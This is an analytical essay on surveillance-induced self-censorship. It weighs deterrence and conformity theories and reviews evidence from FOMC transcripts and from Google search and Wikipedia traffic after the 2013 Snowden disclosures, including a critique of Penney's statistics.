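According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026), the researchers have no data to test the model against, because no method can show what people would have done without the authority. They offer examples of events that are consistent with the model.

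In one example from Penney's research, traffic to Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics fell after the disclosures of June 2013. Daymude and colleagues attribute this to a rise in known surveillance while tolerance and severity stayed the same. Their model gets the direction of the change right, but Penney argues that readers had no legal harm to fear, since reading Wikipedia is lawful and the press reported no arrests for it. If readers agreed, they expected zero severity, and in the model nobody holds back when severity is zero. The example therefore fits only if readers feared some other penalty or thought that the authorities might punish lawful reading.

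In Penney's 2017 survey, personal legal threats and certain government surveillance led to more self-censorship than the mere existence of a statute. This broadly agrees with the model. But Penney told Hendrix that threats chill people more when they are more personal, and he fits this into his own theory of conformity, so the survey can't be used to choose between the two accounts.

Daymude and colleagues use China and Russia as examples of proportional punishment. They assume that both governments tolerate little dissent and punish it in proportion to its severity, so they expect people to express mild dissent and avoid anything stronger. They cite "lying flat", a Chinese meme of 2021 about opting out of hustle culture, which mostly stayed in online spaces where little was at stake. They also predict more self-censorship in Russia than in China, because Russia's newer system inspects internet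 traffic more deeply. This prediction holds only if everything else is equal, and they give no measurements of self-censorship in either country.

Measurements of Twitter use in Hong Kong show that after the national security law of 2020, users deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive subjects. The law lowered tolerance and raised severity at the same time, so the case does not test either alone. The two changes can have opposite effects. If some people are bold enough to defy the rules, a stricter rule requires them to give up more, and some who would have obeyed a looser rule may break the stricter one. If nobody is that bold, lower tolerance makes more people hold back.

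On Gab, a social network, users posted hate speech more often once it was clear that the site allowed it and threatened no serious consequences. This is consistent with growing tolerance of hate speech, though the site may also have attracted people who already wanted to post it.

The authority in the simulated run first loosened and then tightened, as Mao did in the Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57. Mao invited criticism, and when it grew into demands for a share of power, he sent thousands of outspoken critics to penal camps and labour exile. The sequence is similar, but the reasons for tightening differ. The simulated authority tightened because its small experiments reduced its costs, whereas Mao faced a political challenge.

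Two smaller cases support the claim that early resistance gains time. Public protest delayed both Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows 11 and Green Dam, a filtering program that China introduced in 2009. Both later returned in modified form.

### Certainty and severity

In the decision rule, the chance of detection is multiplied by the size of the loss, so doubling either should have the same deterrent effect (leaving s aside). Research on crime contradicts this. Nagin's review of that research, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The US National Institute of Justice takes the same view in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), but it drew on an earlier essay by Nagin and so adds little independent support. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment first as a deterrent, its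 speed second and its severity last.

The evidence on severity comes largely from sudden changes in penalties. Florida tries offenders in adult courts, which punish more heavily, from the age of 18. David Lee and Justin McCrary found only a tiny drop in offending at that birthday, which could easily have been chance. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no apparent effect from longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok did find an effect in California, where a third serious conviction brings 25 years or more. People one conviction away from that sentence had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had narrowly avoided a second serious conviction.

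Adding police has a more consistent effect. In one randomised experiment, police doubled their patrols at some high-crime spots, and crime calls there fell by 6% to 13% compared with other such spots. When the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which depends less on patrols, rose less. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, by being visibly present before anyone commits one.

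He offers an explanation that also applies to the search page. Friends, family and employers may react to an arrest whatever the court later decides, and these informal costs can far exceed the formal penalty. Suppose detection costs someone $900 in lost reputation and $100 in fines. Doubling the fine raises the total by only 10%, while doubling the chance of detection doubles the expected cost. If lawful readers reason like this, a visible watcher with mild powers may chill them more than a rarely seen one with harsh powers.

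A burglar knows he is guilty and expects trouble if caught, but a lawful reader's danger also depends on f, the chance that someone misjudges her. Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment depends on the successive probabilities of arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentence, and that almost all the evidence for its effect concerns arrest. The rule treats halving f as equivalent to halving p, but no research on arrests shows that people do the same, so a promise to judge fairly may reassure readers less than the rule implies.

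Research shows that when punishment is certain, it has to be unpleasant to deter people, but it can be mild. David Weisburd and colleagues ran a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines and found that the imminent threat of even a short stay in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

### Revising the estimate

People's estimates of p should change with experience. Suppose a woman first guesses that the chance of detection is 50%, and gives that guess only as much weight as two past acts, one of them noticed. After eight more acts that nobody notices, her estimate falls to 1 in 10. If somebody notices the next one, it rises to 2 in 11, or about 18%. If she had instead gone unnoticed 98 times, being noticed once would raise her estimate from 1% to only about 2%. Contact with enforcement should therefore affect newcomers more than experienced people.

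To learn how likely they are to be noticed, people need to find out when someone has noticed them. A burglar usually learns that the police have caught him, but a person whose searches an agency records may never hear about it, so she can infer little from hearing nothing. She might keep an exaggerated fear for years. If fear stops her from searching, she also cannot discover that searching has no consequences.

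The findings on enforcement itself are less clear. Randi Hjalmarsson used an American survey of young people to study the move from juvenile to adult courts. When they reached the age of majority, young men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points on average, as the law would suggest, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

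Prison doesn't seem to make people more careful either. Nagin and his colleagues found that, compared with punishments such as probation, it has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it. Prisoners may still learn something about the risk of being caught, but losing a job or meeting other offenders could cancel out any new caution. Researchers could test this better by asking the same people to estimate that risk before and after an arrest, and then tracking their behaviour.

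### Whether people calculate at all

Penney objects that deterrence requires "a very specific set of conditions not often present". He cites Robinson and Darley, who say that offenders commonly don't know the law and don't expect to lose more than they gain. He concludes that a deterrence-based theory of chilling effects is empirically weak and can't predict when chill will occur or how strong it will be. He is a little more cautious in his interview with Hendrix, describing deterrence theory as weakened but not wholly discredited.

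The objection is weaker for people who already believe that someone is watching, because Penney's evidence mostly concerns the effects of legal penalties. It shows that a new statute often fails to change behaviour, as one would expect if few people hear of it. Tyler, whose earlier work Penney cites against deterrence, writes that people's estimates of risk often, though not always, have a significant effect on how often they break rules. Both rely on the criminologist Raymond Paternoster. Penney quotes his doubts about how well criminal penalties deter, and Tyler cites him on the influence of perceived risk. These positions are compatible, because a penalty can fail to deter when it never changes what people believe.

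The rule doesn't require exact calculation. The woman at the search page makes the same choice whether she puts the chance of detection at 1% or 9%, because both are below her break-even point of 10%. She only needs a rough sense of whether the search is worth the trouble. Across a large population, surveillance reduces the number of searches as long as some people near their break-even point respond to it, even if most people never think about it.

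The rule can account for Penney's point about lawful reading, because the loss may include a place on a watch list, an embarrassing leak, or the discomfort of being seen, even if no further harm follows. But if researchers can set that discomfort at whatever value fits, no result could count against the rule. They have to measure it separately, for instance by asking people beforehand how much they mind being seen.

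Another test would keep the surveillance but give some participants a credible guarantee that nobody will ever use the records against them, which brings f close to zero. People who calculate the risk should then search more, though how much more depends on how much they mind being seen. Penney expects many people to hold back without being aware of it, so a guarantee might barely change their behaviour. If people avoid a page they rate as safe, and don't report minding who sees them, conformity to an audience explains their behaviour better than calculation does.

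## Conforming to an audience

People change their behaviour even for observers who have no power to punish them. In a book review for the law journal *SCRIPTed*, Chen (2026) describes a crowded bus stop where passengers form a line although no rule requires one. A passenger could push in without breaking any law, but the others might scold her, so she queues, or stands aside and boards last.

Chen uses the scene to introduce Penney's theory that a chilling effect is an act of conformity. In his 2022 article, Penney traces most chilling effects to uncertainty. When a person isn't sure whether an act is lawful, or who may be watching, she does what she thinks other people would do or approve of. The woman who wants to know about nerve agents may instead read about the treaty that bans chemical weapons, because it feels like a more respectable subject.

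Social psychologists distinguish two reasons for following others. Under informational influence, people take what others do as evidence of what is correct. Under normative influence, they conform to gain approval and avoid rejection. Surveillance should mainly strengthen normative influence, because people can only disapprove of acts they know about.

Norms can govern behaviour where the law has little influence. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California, and found that when animals strayed, the ranchers ignored trespass law and settled the damage by local custom. They believed that neighbours would gossip about anyone who broke the custom and that the family's reputation would suffer.

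The decision rule in the previous section can account for some of this conformity because it includes a term, s, for the discomfort of being seen. According to conformity theory, people may also change their behavior without noticing, and the direction of the change depends on what the audience expects. If the woman's searches appeared on a screen in front of toxicology students, she might search more. Researchers could test this by keeping the observers' power the same and varying only what participants believe the observers think.

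The theory also changes what counts as evidence of a chill. In 2013 the law professor Eric Posner argued that Americans had become no less politically active during twelve years of growing surveillance. Penney replies that people can talk as much as before while saying safer things. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a count of posts or meetings cannot show whether people have changed what they say. Researchers need records of what people said before and after the audience arrived.

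### Experiments on conformity

In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary, but a still light in the dark appears to move. People's answers varied widely when they judged alone but converged when they sat in groups of three and answered aloud. When they later judged alone again, they kept to the group's answer.

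Nobody threatened Sherif's participants, and they kept to the standard they had picked up even after the audience was gone, as self-discipline would require. But they had no other basis for judging and no reason to prefer their own estimates. The woman at the search page already wants something, and a norm would have to overcome that desire.

Participants in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s compared the lengths of lines after several accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, although people judging alone almost never gave it. About a quarter of participants never conformed. When Asch let people write their answers privately after hearing the others, they conformed much less. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) also found that anonymous participants gave fewer wrong answers than those who answered face to face, but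 still more than people judging alone. The audience therefore accounts for part of the conformity, and the example set by others for the rest.

Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming Effect*, brought social psychology research on conformity into the debate about American free-speech law. They conclude that surveillance makes people conform to what they think are their group's norms, even without realizing it. They also argue that uncertainty about modern surveillance strengthens the effect. The classic experiments best support the first claim when the audience is in the room. When an agency records a person's searches, she can't see its reaction and has to guess what it expects, so she may follow a stricter standard than the agency's.

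The experiment closest to state surveillance is White and Zimbardo's, first reported in 1975. They told some participants that video recordings of their opinions on marijuana would go to the FBI, and separately varied whether they made the recordings, so that they could compare the effect of the threat with that of the camera. According to the abstract, which Hacking with Care's *The “chilling effects” of surveillance on freedom of speech* (2014), a post on an activist website, reprints, one theory predicted that people would avoid expressing opinions. An opposing theory, based on what psychologists call reactance, predicted that people who felt their freedom threatened would assert their opinions and attack whoever threatened them.

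The journalist Glenn Greenwald gives the main results in *No Place to Hide* (2014). Of the participants who had received no threat, 77% argued for legalising marijuana, compared with 44% of those who had received one. The threatened participants were also more likely to seek the researchers' approval, for instance by asking whether their answer was all right (31%, compared with 7% of the others).

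Either conformity or calculation could explain the fall from 77% to 44%. Marijuana was illegal, and a cautious person might not want the FBI to have a film of her defending it. Conformity better explains the requests for approval, because a researcher's reassurance offers no protection from the FBI, though anxious people may ask for reassurance about anything. White and Zimbardo also concluded that the inhibition came with less respect for the government. If so, the participants said what they thought the watcher wanted to hear but respected it less for making them do so, which is nearly the opposite of adopting its standard.

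Observation affects some kinds of behaviour more than others. Penney cites a review of studies by Alex Bradley and colleagues, which found that observed people acted more generously or cooperatively when the observers were passive, when the task had real consequences, and when participants' own interests conflicted with the group's.

### Penney's four factors

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2025), the book that grew out of the article, names four factors that cause or strengthen a chill: observation, uncertainty, personal targeting, and power and authority. Penney explained in his interview with Hendrix that people who know someone is watching move towards the norms of the group they identify with. They do so more when they are unsure about the law, about who collects their data or about what will happen to it. The effect grows as a threat becomes more personal, so a person who has reason to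 think the police are interested in her or her group will hold back more than one who knows only that mass surveillance exists. It also grows with the watcher's power over her.

Penney gives the example of US immigration officers telling protesters that they are in a database. Even if no such database exists, the remark makes a protester feel observed and unsure what being listed might mean for her. The officer speaks with the authority of the government and addresses her personally.

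People may also be uncertain about who their audience is. On social media, a person's employer, relatives and old friends may all read the same post, so she can't adjust it to suit each of them. The researchers Alice Marwick and danah boyd call this "context collapse" and found that some users cope by censoring themselves or withdrawing. This can happen even when no reader is hostile, because each additional audience has its own expectations and fewer remarks suit everyone.

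Evidence on vague laws gives mixed support to this part of the theory. In experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel, people relied more on social norms when the law was more ambiguous, but the ambiguity also let them interpret the law to suit their own interests. Penney concludes that vague statutes often lead to non-compliance and chill people less than Schauer supposed. Uncertainty can therefore make people less restrained as well as more, perhaps depending on whether they see an advantage in it.

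Penney's evidence on personal targeting comes from his 2017 survey, in which scenarios involving surveillance or a personal legal threat chilled people more than one involving a new statute. The statute was aimed at online harassment, and many respondents said it would have a good influence. Penney gave the scenarios personalisation scores, from 1 for the statute to 3 for the legal threat, and fitted a rising "chilling effects curve" to the combined responses. He proposes using the curve to predict how strong the chill would be in other settings.

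The curve can't support that use. He fitted a quadratic, which can pass exactly through any three points, so the close fit isn't evidence that the relationship has that shape. The scores of 1, 2 and 3 are ranks, and there is no evidence that the step from a statute to surveillance equals the step from surveillance to a threat. The scenarios also differ in more than personalisation, since a letter threatening legal action is more frightening than a new statute as well as more personal.

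### Objections to the theory

Chen's strongly favourable review praises the book for closing the gap between legal theory and empirical research, and finds only a "minor drawback" in its heavy focus on American cases. The book touches on European rules for online platforms and on surveillance in China, but Chen wanted more on how online chilling effects develop through globalisation. This may be more than a minor gap for a theory about norms, because if people conform to what their group expects, the same surveillance could have different effects where expectations differ. Evidence from one country can't show how large those differences are.

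The sociologist Karen Levy also finds the argument persuasive, but her *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects* (2022) objects that theories of this sort often assume a "flat subject", leaving out who is chilled and with what consequences. The omission matters because people who differ from the norm give up the most when they conform. Someone whose religion, politics or private life already matches what the audience expects gives up almost nothing under observation, while her neighbour may have to hide much of what she does. Averaging the two would understate the harm to the neighbour. Penney treats a chill on marginalised groups as a reason to condemn its source, but this is a rule for judging chilling effects already found, and it does not predict who will suffer them.

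Penney's account of groups raises a further difficulty. He told Hendrix that people under observation don't always become more polite, because they conform to the group they identify with, and in some groups the norm is to harass others. This may well be true, but a theory that can explain silence, blandness and abuse as responses to the same surveillance can explain almost any result, unless researchers establish beforehand which group each person identifies with and what she thinks it expects.

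Penney also says that humans are "wired to be chilled" because ancestors who defied their group were less likely to survive. This might explain why the tendency exists, but it doesn't show how strong it is or when someone will stand out instead. For example, it doesn't explain why a quarter of Asch's participants never gave in, since they had the same ancestry as the rest.

### Reputation and conformity in formal models

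Economists have derived conformity from models in which people care what an audience thinks of them and the audience draws conclusions from what it sees. These models do not assume an instinct to conform.

Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes observing an expert's actions from observing the consequences of those actions. Suppose a board hires an adviser to say whether the company should keep or change its strategy. Keeping it is right 70% of the time. Six in ten advisers are competent and always receive correct information, while the others' information is no better than a coin toss. An adviser doesn't know which kind she is. If her information favours a change, a change is right 63% of the time, so she should recommend it.

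Now suppose that the board sees only her recommendation and judges her by it. Competent advisers receive information favouring change 30% of the time, and other advisers 50% of the time. If all advisers were honest, the board would consider an adviser 47% likely to be competent if she recommended a change, and 68% likely if she recommended keeping the strategy. An adviser who cares only about her reputation will therefore recommend keeping it, regardless of her information. Her recommendation is then right 70% of the time, whereas honest advice would be right 80% of the time. The board also learns nothing about who is competent, because everyone gives the same advice.

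If the board instead sees only whether the advice proved right, the adviser does best to follow her information. A correct recommendation raises the chance that she is competent to 75%, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. In this example she would also be honest if the board saw both her advice and the result. Prat shows more generally that observing actions can do less harm when consequences are also observed.

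Prat studied experts and their employers, but the distinction also applies to surveillance. A search log records what someone looked up but seldom what came of it. The observer is like the board that sees only the recommendation, and a person who cares about the observer's opinion has reason to search for what a respectable person would.

*Image versus Information* (2020), by S. Nageeb Ali and Roland Bénabou, considers an authority that wants people to contribute to a public good, such as saving water. People contribute partly because they value the good and partly to look public-spirited. Publicity strengthens their concern for appearances and so raises contributions cheaply. But the authority also wants to learn from these contributions how much people value the good, so that it can decide how much of its own money to spend. It doesn't know exactly how strongly they care about appearances.

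In a simplified example of the trade-off, a town's average contribution is V + xμ, where V is the part that reflects residents' values, x is the degree of publicity, and μ is the strength of residents' concern for appearances. The authority is uncertain about V, with a standard deviation of 2, and about μ, which has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Publicity (x) | Average rise in contributions | Share of the variation in contributions that reflects what people value |
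|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 12 | 20% |

If the authority knew μ exactly, it could subtract the effect of publicity and lose no information. Because it doesn't, it can't be sure whether high contributions come from residents who value the scheme or from residents who fear looking selfish. It could therefore keep promoting a norm long after most people had stopped believing in it. Ali and Bénabou conclude that privacy should generally be greater in a society whose values change quickly, since the authority then has more to learn.

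In *An Informational Theory of Privacy* (2020), Jann and Schottmüller, the economists who modelled Bentham's prison, also argue that privacy can improve the information available to a society, contrary to the view that it merely lets people hide facts that others could use. In a simple example, 100 residents vote on legalising marijuana. Sixty favour legalisation, and 18 of them use the drug. Of the 40 opponents, two use it. A local employer refuses to promote anyone it thinks is more than 25% likely to be a user.

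In a secret ballot, the measure passes by 60 to 40. The employer knows only that 20% of residents use marijuana, so it denies nobody a promotion. If the ballot were open and everyone voted honestly, the employer would estimate a 30% chance that each supporter uses marijuana and deny promotions to all 60, including the 42 who don't use it. But the supporters can foresee this. If a supporter values a promotion at $5,000 and her vote at $20, because it is unlikely to decide the result, she votes against the measure. The others do the same, and it fails by 100 to 0.

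The employer gains nothing from the open ballot, because a unanimous vote doesn't help it tell users from anyone else. The town keeps a law that most residents want to change, and each supporter of change may conclude from the result that she is alone. If some supporters were bold enough to vote honestly, the employer would learn something, and whether privacy was better overall would depend on how much that information was worth.

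People in all three models know they are conforming and, like the simulated dissenters in the previous section, would be honest again once the pressure ended. People who conform without noticing might take longer to change back.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, part of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, sets US interest rates. Transcripts of its meetings are a rare record of what people said before and after they learned that outsiders would read their words. Nineteen officials take part when all posts are filled, and twelve of them vote. Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then recorded over the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that typed transcripts survived. The committee then agreed to publish them after a delay of about five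 years.

Before October 1993, members spoke in front of their colleagues and thought that only insiders would know what they said, so the early transcripts don't show unobserved behaviour. Since the pressure for disclosure came from outside, the committee's debates are unlikely to have caused the change.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage used transcripts from the years around the change to record whether each member, when speaking, agreed with the interest rate that Greenspan proposed. Members became less likely to voice disagreement once they knew that the transcripts would be published. Votes alone would have missed much of the disagreement, because members often disagreed aloud and then voted with the chairman. In an earlier article on the transcripts of 1989 to 1997, Meade found that members disagreed about interest rates in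 roughly 30% of their statements of position, but formally dissented in only about 7.5% of votes.

Prat's model predicts the fall in dissent, but comparing the years before and after 1993 can't rule out other causes. The economy was in recession at the start of the 1990s and grew steadily later, which may have left members with less to argue about. In February 1994 the committee also began announcing changes in interest rates on the day it made them. Members who disagreed may have taken their objections to Greenspan privately before the meeting, a form of substitution that the transcripts wouldn't show.

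Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat dealt with some of these problems in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used a computer program to sort the words spoken at 149 meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006, into 40 topics. They then used a difference-in-differences design to compare how less and more experienced members changed after 1993. Newcomers have more reputation still to make, so publication should affect them more, while a recession or a change in how the committee announces its decisions should affect all members about equally.

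Publication had opposite effects on newcomers in the two main parts of the meeting. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newcomers covered more topics and cited figures more often, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. When the committee debated what to do about interest rates, they took less part. Hansen and his colleagues interpret the added preparation as discipline and the withdrawal from debate as conformity.

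To weigh discipline against conformity, they measured a speaker's influence by whether other members later took up the topics she had raised. Less experienced members became more influential after 1993, and the study concludes that discipline probably outweighed conformity. That conclusion depends on treating influence as a sign of useful information, but colleagues may have taken up a newcomer's topics because everyone now wanted to sound well informed to future readers. The comparison also uses experienced members as its baseline, so it would miss any increase in caution that was the same for all members. Neither study establishes whether the committee set interest rates better or worse once its members knew that outsiders would read what they said.

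## Searching and reading after the June 2013 disclosures

On 6 June 2013 *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. They described PRISM, a program under which the NSA collected data from nine technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Internet users around the world learned, much as the Federal Reserve's committee had in 1993, that outsiders might read their words.

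Researchers treated the June 2013 disclosures as a natural experiment because public knowledge of the surveillance changed abruptly while the surveillance itself did not. According to the NSA's slides, Microsoft's part in PRISM began in September 2007 and Google's in January 2009, more than four years before most users heard of it. If people began avoiding certain searches in the middle of June 2013, the news is a likely cause. In a 2014 survey that Penney cites, 87% of American adults had heard at least a little about the government collecting phone and online communications, and 43% had heard a lot.

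Several stories broke together, though, so researchers can estimate the effect of the whole run of disclosures but not of PRISM alone. On the same day, people learned that a secret court had ordered phone companies, including Verizon, to hand over records of all calls, and further leaks followed for months. The news also reached everyone at once, which left no group of unaware users to compare with. Researchers instead compared topics, checking whether interest fell more for those that might attract the government's attention than for harmless ones. This works only if interest in both kinds would otherwise have changed in the same way.

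### Searches on Google

Alex Marthews, who runs the privacy advocacy group Digital Fourth, and Catherine Tucker, a professor at MIT's business school, were the first to try this with search data. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker recalls that Marthews thought the disclosures might affect searching and she suspected they wouldn't. They published the first version of *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) in March 2014 and kept revising it.

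They chose 282 search terms from three lists. One was a Department of Homeland Security list for analysts who monitor social media. For the second, they asked young, well-educated people at a shared office for startups in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to think of searches that would embarrass them but would not interest the security services. The third was Google's own list of the top 50 searches of 2013. They stopped at 50 partly because a top-100 list would have included "Edward Snowden", at number 97.

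For each term, they collected weekly figures for all of 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners: Canada, China, Mexico, Japan, Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom, France, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

The Homeland Security list includes words like "agriculture", so a term's presence on it is a poor measure of how risky the term feels to search for. Marthews and Tucker therefore recruited nearly 6,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each person rated one term on how likely searching for it was to get someone into trouble with the US government, and how likely it was to cause trouble with a friend.

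The figures came from Google Trends, which does not publish the number of searches. It divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100. If searches for "anthrax" stay at 1,000 a week throughout the year while total searches grow by 5%, the index for "anthrax" drops by nearly 5%.

Difference-in-differences deals with much of this problem because growth in total searching also lowers the index for harmless terms. If the index for risky terms falls from 20 to 18 while the index for harmless terms rises from 20 to 20.4, the estimated effect is a fall of 2.4 points.

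Marthews and Tucker found that searches fell for terms that raters thought might bring trouble with the government. In the United States these were the main terms affected. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, American searches showed no such change for popular terms or for personally sensitive ones such as "abortion" and "herpes". In the other ten countries, searches also fell on average for personally sensitive terms, such as "eating disorder".

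The American pattern would make sense if people feared the government but not their friends. The foreign pattern is harder to explain, because the NSA was unlikely to tell a Brazilian's friends what she had looked up. Perhaps the news made foreigners trust Google less with anything private. Marthews and Tucker raise the related possibility that surveillance could cost American internet companies business abroad.

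Some press reports greatly overstated the change in Americans' searches. StatsChat's *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" and described the change as small but definite.

### Which figure is which

Some accounts of this research put the fall at about 5%, and others at about 10%. Tucker gave the 5% figure in April 2014 for searches of government-sensitive terms made in the United States, as measured by the Trends index. The same figure appears in the 2015 draft that Penney cites.

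The 10% figure comes from the 29 April 2015 version of *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* and describes the index for "high government trouble" terms across the whole dataset, not just the United States. Priceonomics, a data journalism website, presents it as the difference between the average index before and after 6 June, alongside a smaller rise for low-trouble terms.

An article in Vice quotes a third figure from an early version, an overall fall of roughly 2.2 percentage points. This figure is in points on the index, not a percentage of searches. A fall of 2.2 points would be about 17% from 13.3, the average value of the index across all terms and countries, and 10% from a starting value of 22.

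Whichever figure one uses, the comparison terms may exaggerate the relative fall in sensitive searches. Google compiled its list of top searches in mid-December 2013, so some terms may have been on it because of events in the second half of the year, and searches for those terms would have risen after June anyway. Marthews and Tucker reduced other risks by controlling for the amount of news coverage and by repeating the analysis for other periods.

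The results are also more reliable for some countries than for others. Google was not among the two largest search engines in China in 2013 and had only a small share in South Korea. Many people in China who used it connected through virtual private networks that made them appear to be somewhere else. The ratings came from one pool of online workers, who may have misjudged what would feel risky to someone in Saudi Arabia.

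### Views of 48 Wikipedia articles

Penney wanted data that recorded actual use and ran for longer than a year. Wikipedia publishes the number of times readers load each article, so in 2016 he applied the same idea to reading. He matched the terrorism keywords from the Homeland Security document to 48 English-language articles, which ranged from "Dirty bomb", "Car bomb" and "Al-Qaeda" to "Nigeria", "Nationalism" and "Pirates". The articles drew more than 81 million views in the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014.

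To check that people found these subjects sensitive, Penney asked 415 Mechanical Turk workers to rate them from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 1.95 for how likely they were to get into trouble if the government found out they had read about a subject. Improvised explosive devices had the highest rating, 2.82, which is still below the midpoint of the scale. The average was higher, at 2.62, for whether they would avoid a subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Mentioning the monitoring in the question may have prompted some of the caution.

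Penney first compared the articles' average monthly views, which fell by 526,614, from 2,775,709 before June 2013 to 2,249,095 afterwards. He reports this as a drop of about 19.5%, but the drop calculated from his figures is 19.0%.

An average hides the direction in which views were already moving. If readers had been losing interest for a year, the later months would have a lower average with or without Snowden. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, whose equation is

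Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × postslope

Y is the number of views in a month, and β₀ is the level at the start. β₁ is the monthly rise or fall before June 2013, β₂ is the sudden change in level at the break, and β₃ is the change in the monthly trend afterwards, so the new trend is β₁ + β₃.

With all 48 articles included, views suddenly dropped by an estimated 995,085, about 34% of the 2,960,778 views in May 2013. The change in trend was not statistically significant.

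Two spikes in views of the article on Hamas distorted this result. The article averaged about 72,000 views in other months, but it drew 928,533 in November 2012, when Israel fought Hamas in Gaza for eight days, and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel began a longer operation there. The second spike came one month before the end of the data and pulled the later trend line upwards.

Penney therefore dropped the Hamas article and fitted the lines again. The first line starts at 2,289,153 views and rises by 41,421 a month, reaching about 3 million by May 2013. At the break it drops by 693,617, or 24% of the 2,893,553 views that the 47 articles drew in May. The trend also changes by −67,513 a month, from a rise of 41,421 to a fall of 26,092. Penney reads the drop as an immediate chill and the reversed trend as a sign of a long-term, possibly permanent chill.

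The long-term claim depends heavily on leaving out the Hamas article. With it included, the later trend still rises slightly. He has a sound reason for removing it, because a war explains the spikes in its views. But the claim also assumes that interest would have kept growing at the old rate. At that rate, the remaining articles would have drawn about 3.6 million views in August 2014, while the later trend gives fewer than 2 million. Taken literally, this means the disclosures reduced views of these articles by nearly half within 15 months.

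The Gaza spikes came a year after the disclosures, when huge numbers of people went to an article about an organisation on the terrorism list. Penney suggests that their interest may have outweighed their worry about surveillance, or that the war brought in readers who knew or cared less about it, but his data can't show which explanation is right.

### Testing the Wikipedia result

Total views of English Wikipedia fell by about 1.5 billion, or 15%, at the same point. Penney subtracts this from the fall of just under 25% for the 47 articles and concludes that 10 points remain, twice the 5% that Marthews and Tucker found. The subtraction is a reasonable approximation. If views fell to 85% of their earlier level across the site and to 76% for the 47 articles, those articles had about 11% fewer views than the general fall alone would have produced, or some 260,000 fewer a month.

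This subtraction assumes that whatever reduced traffic to the rest of Wikipedia reduced traffic to these articles equally. Penney could not create a true control group to test that, since the news reached everybody, so he looked for similar but harmless articles using other keywords from the same Homeland Security document. One group covered domestic security agencies, another infrastructure such as bridges and airports. He added the most popular articles of 2012 to 2014, including "Breaking Bad" and "Game of Thrones". He also narrowed the terrorism group to the 30 articles that his raters found most sensitive, leaving out the one on ammonium nitrate because of an abnormal month.

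The table gives the fall at the break for each group. The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if nothing had really changed in June 2013. The row for the 17 less sensitive articles follows by subtraction from Penney's estimates and does not appear in his study.

| Group | Views lost at the break | Share of views before it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism articles | 995,085 | 34% | under 0.001 |
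| 47 articles, without Hamas | 693,617 | 24% | under 0.001 |
| 30 most sensitive articles | 225,867 | 26% | under 0.001 |
| The other 17 articles | 467,750 | 22% | not calculated |
| 23 domestic security articles | 90,921 | 19% | 0.010 |
| The same 23, after correction | 28,516 | 7% | 0.508 |
| 34 infrastructure articles | 12,721 | 2% | 0.773 |
| 26 most popular articles | 1,716,643 | 7% | 0.531 |
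| All of English Wikipedia | 1.5 billion | 15% | under 0.001 |

The domestic security articles are the closest in subject to the terrorism articles, and the result for them is unsettled. Penney describes their fall as not statistically significant, but the p-value in his table is 0.010, which most researchers would call significant. He then corrects for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, which makes 32 months of data less informative than they look. After the correction, the fall shrinks to 7% and could easily be chance, while the 30 terrorism articles still fall by 25%.

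However, he tests each group separately and never tests the difference between them. Judging by his standard errors, the corrected gap of 18 points has a margin of error of roughly 25 points, so it might be zero. The gap between the terrorism and infrastructure articles is about 24 points, with a margin of roughly 20, so it is probably real.

But the infrastructure articles had been losing about 11,000 views a month since the start of 2012, while the terrorism articles were gaining. Because the two groups were already moving in opposite directions, they may not have moved together after June even without the disclosures. The domestic security group is a weak comparison for a different reason. It includes the articles on espionage and the Central Intelligence Agency, which readers may have looked up because of Snowden, and those extra views would hide part of any fall that would have happened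 anyway.

The 17 articles that Penney left out when he narrowed the group are a better comparison. Most are about countries, such as Iraq, Iran, Pakistan and Somalia, or subjects such as nationalism and pirates, which his raters considered among the least risky on the list. These articles lost 22% of their views at the break, compared with 26% for the sensitive ones, and account for two-thirds of the total drop. Their trend also reversed, from a gain of about 15,300 views a month to a loss of about 14,100. The ammonium nitrate article is among them and may distort the figures a little. Still, if readers had feared what the government would think, articles like "Car bomb" should have lost a much larger share of their readers than articles like "Nigeria".

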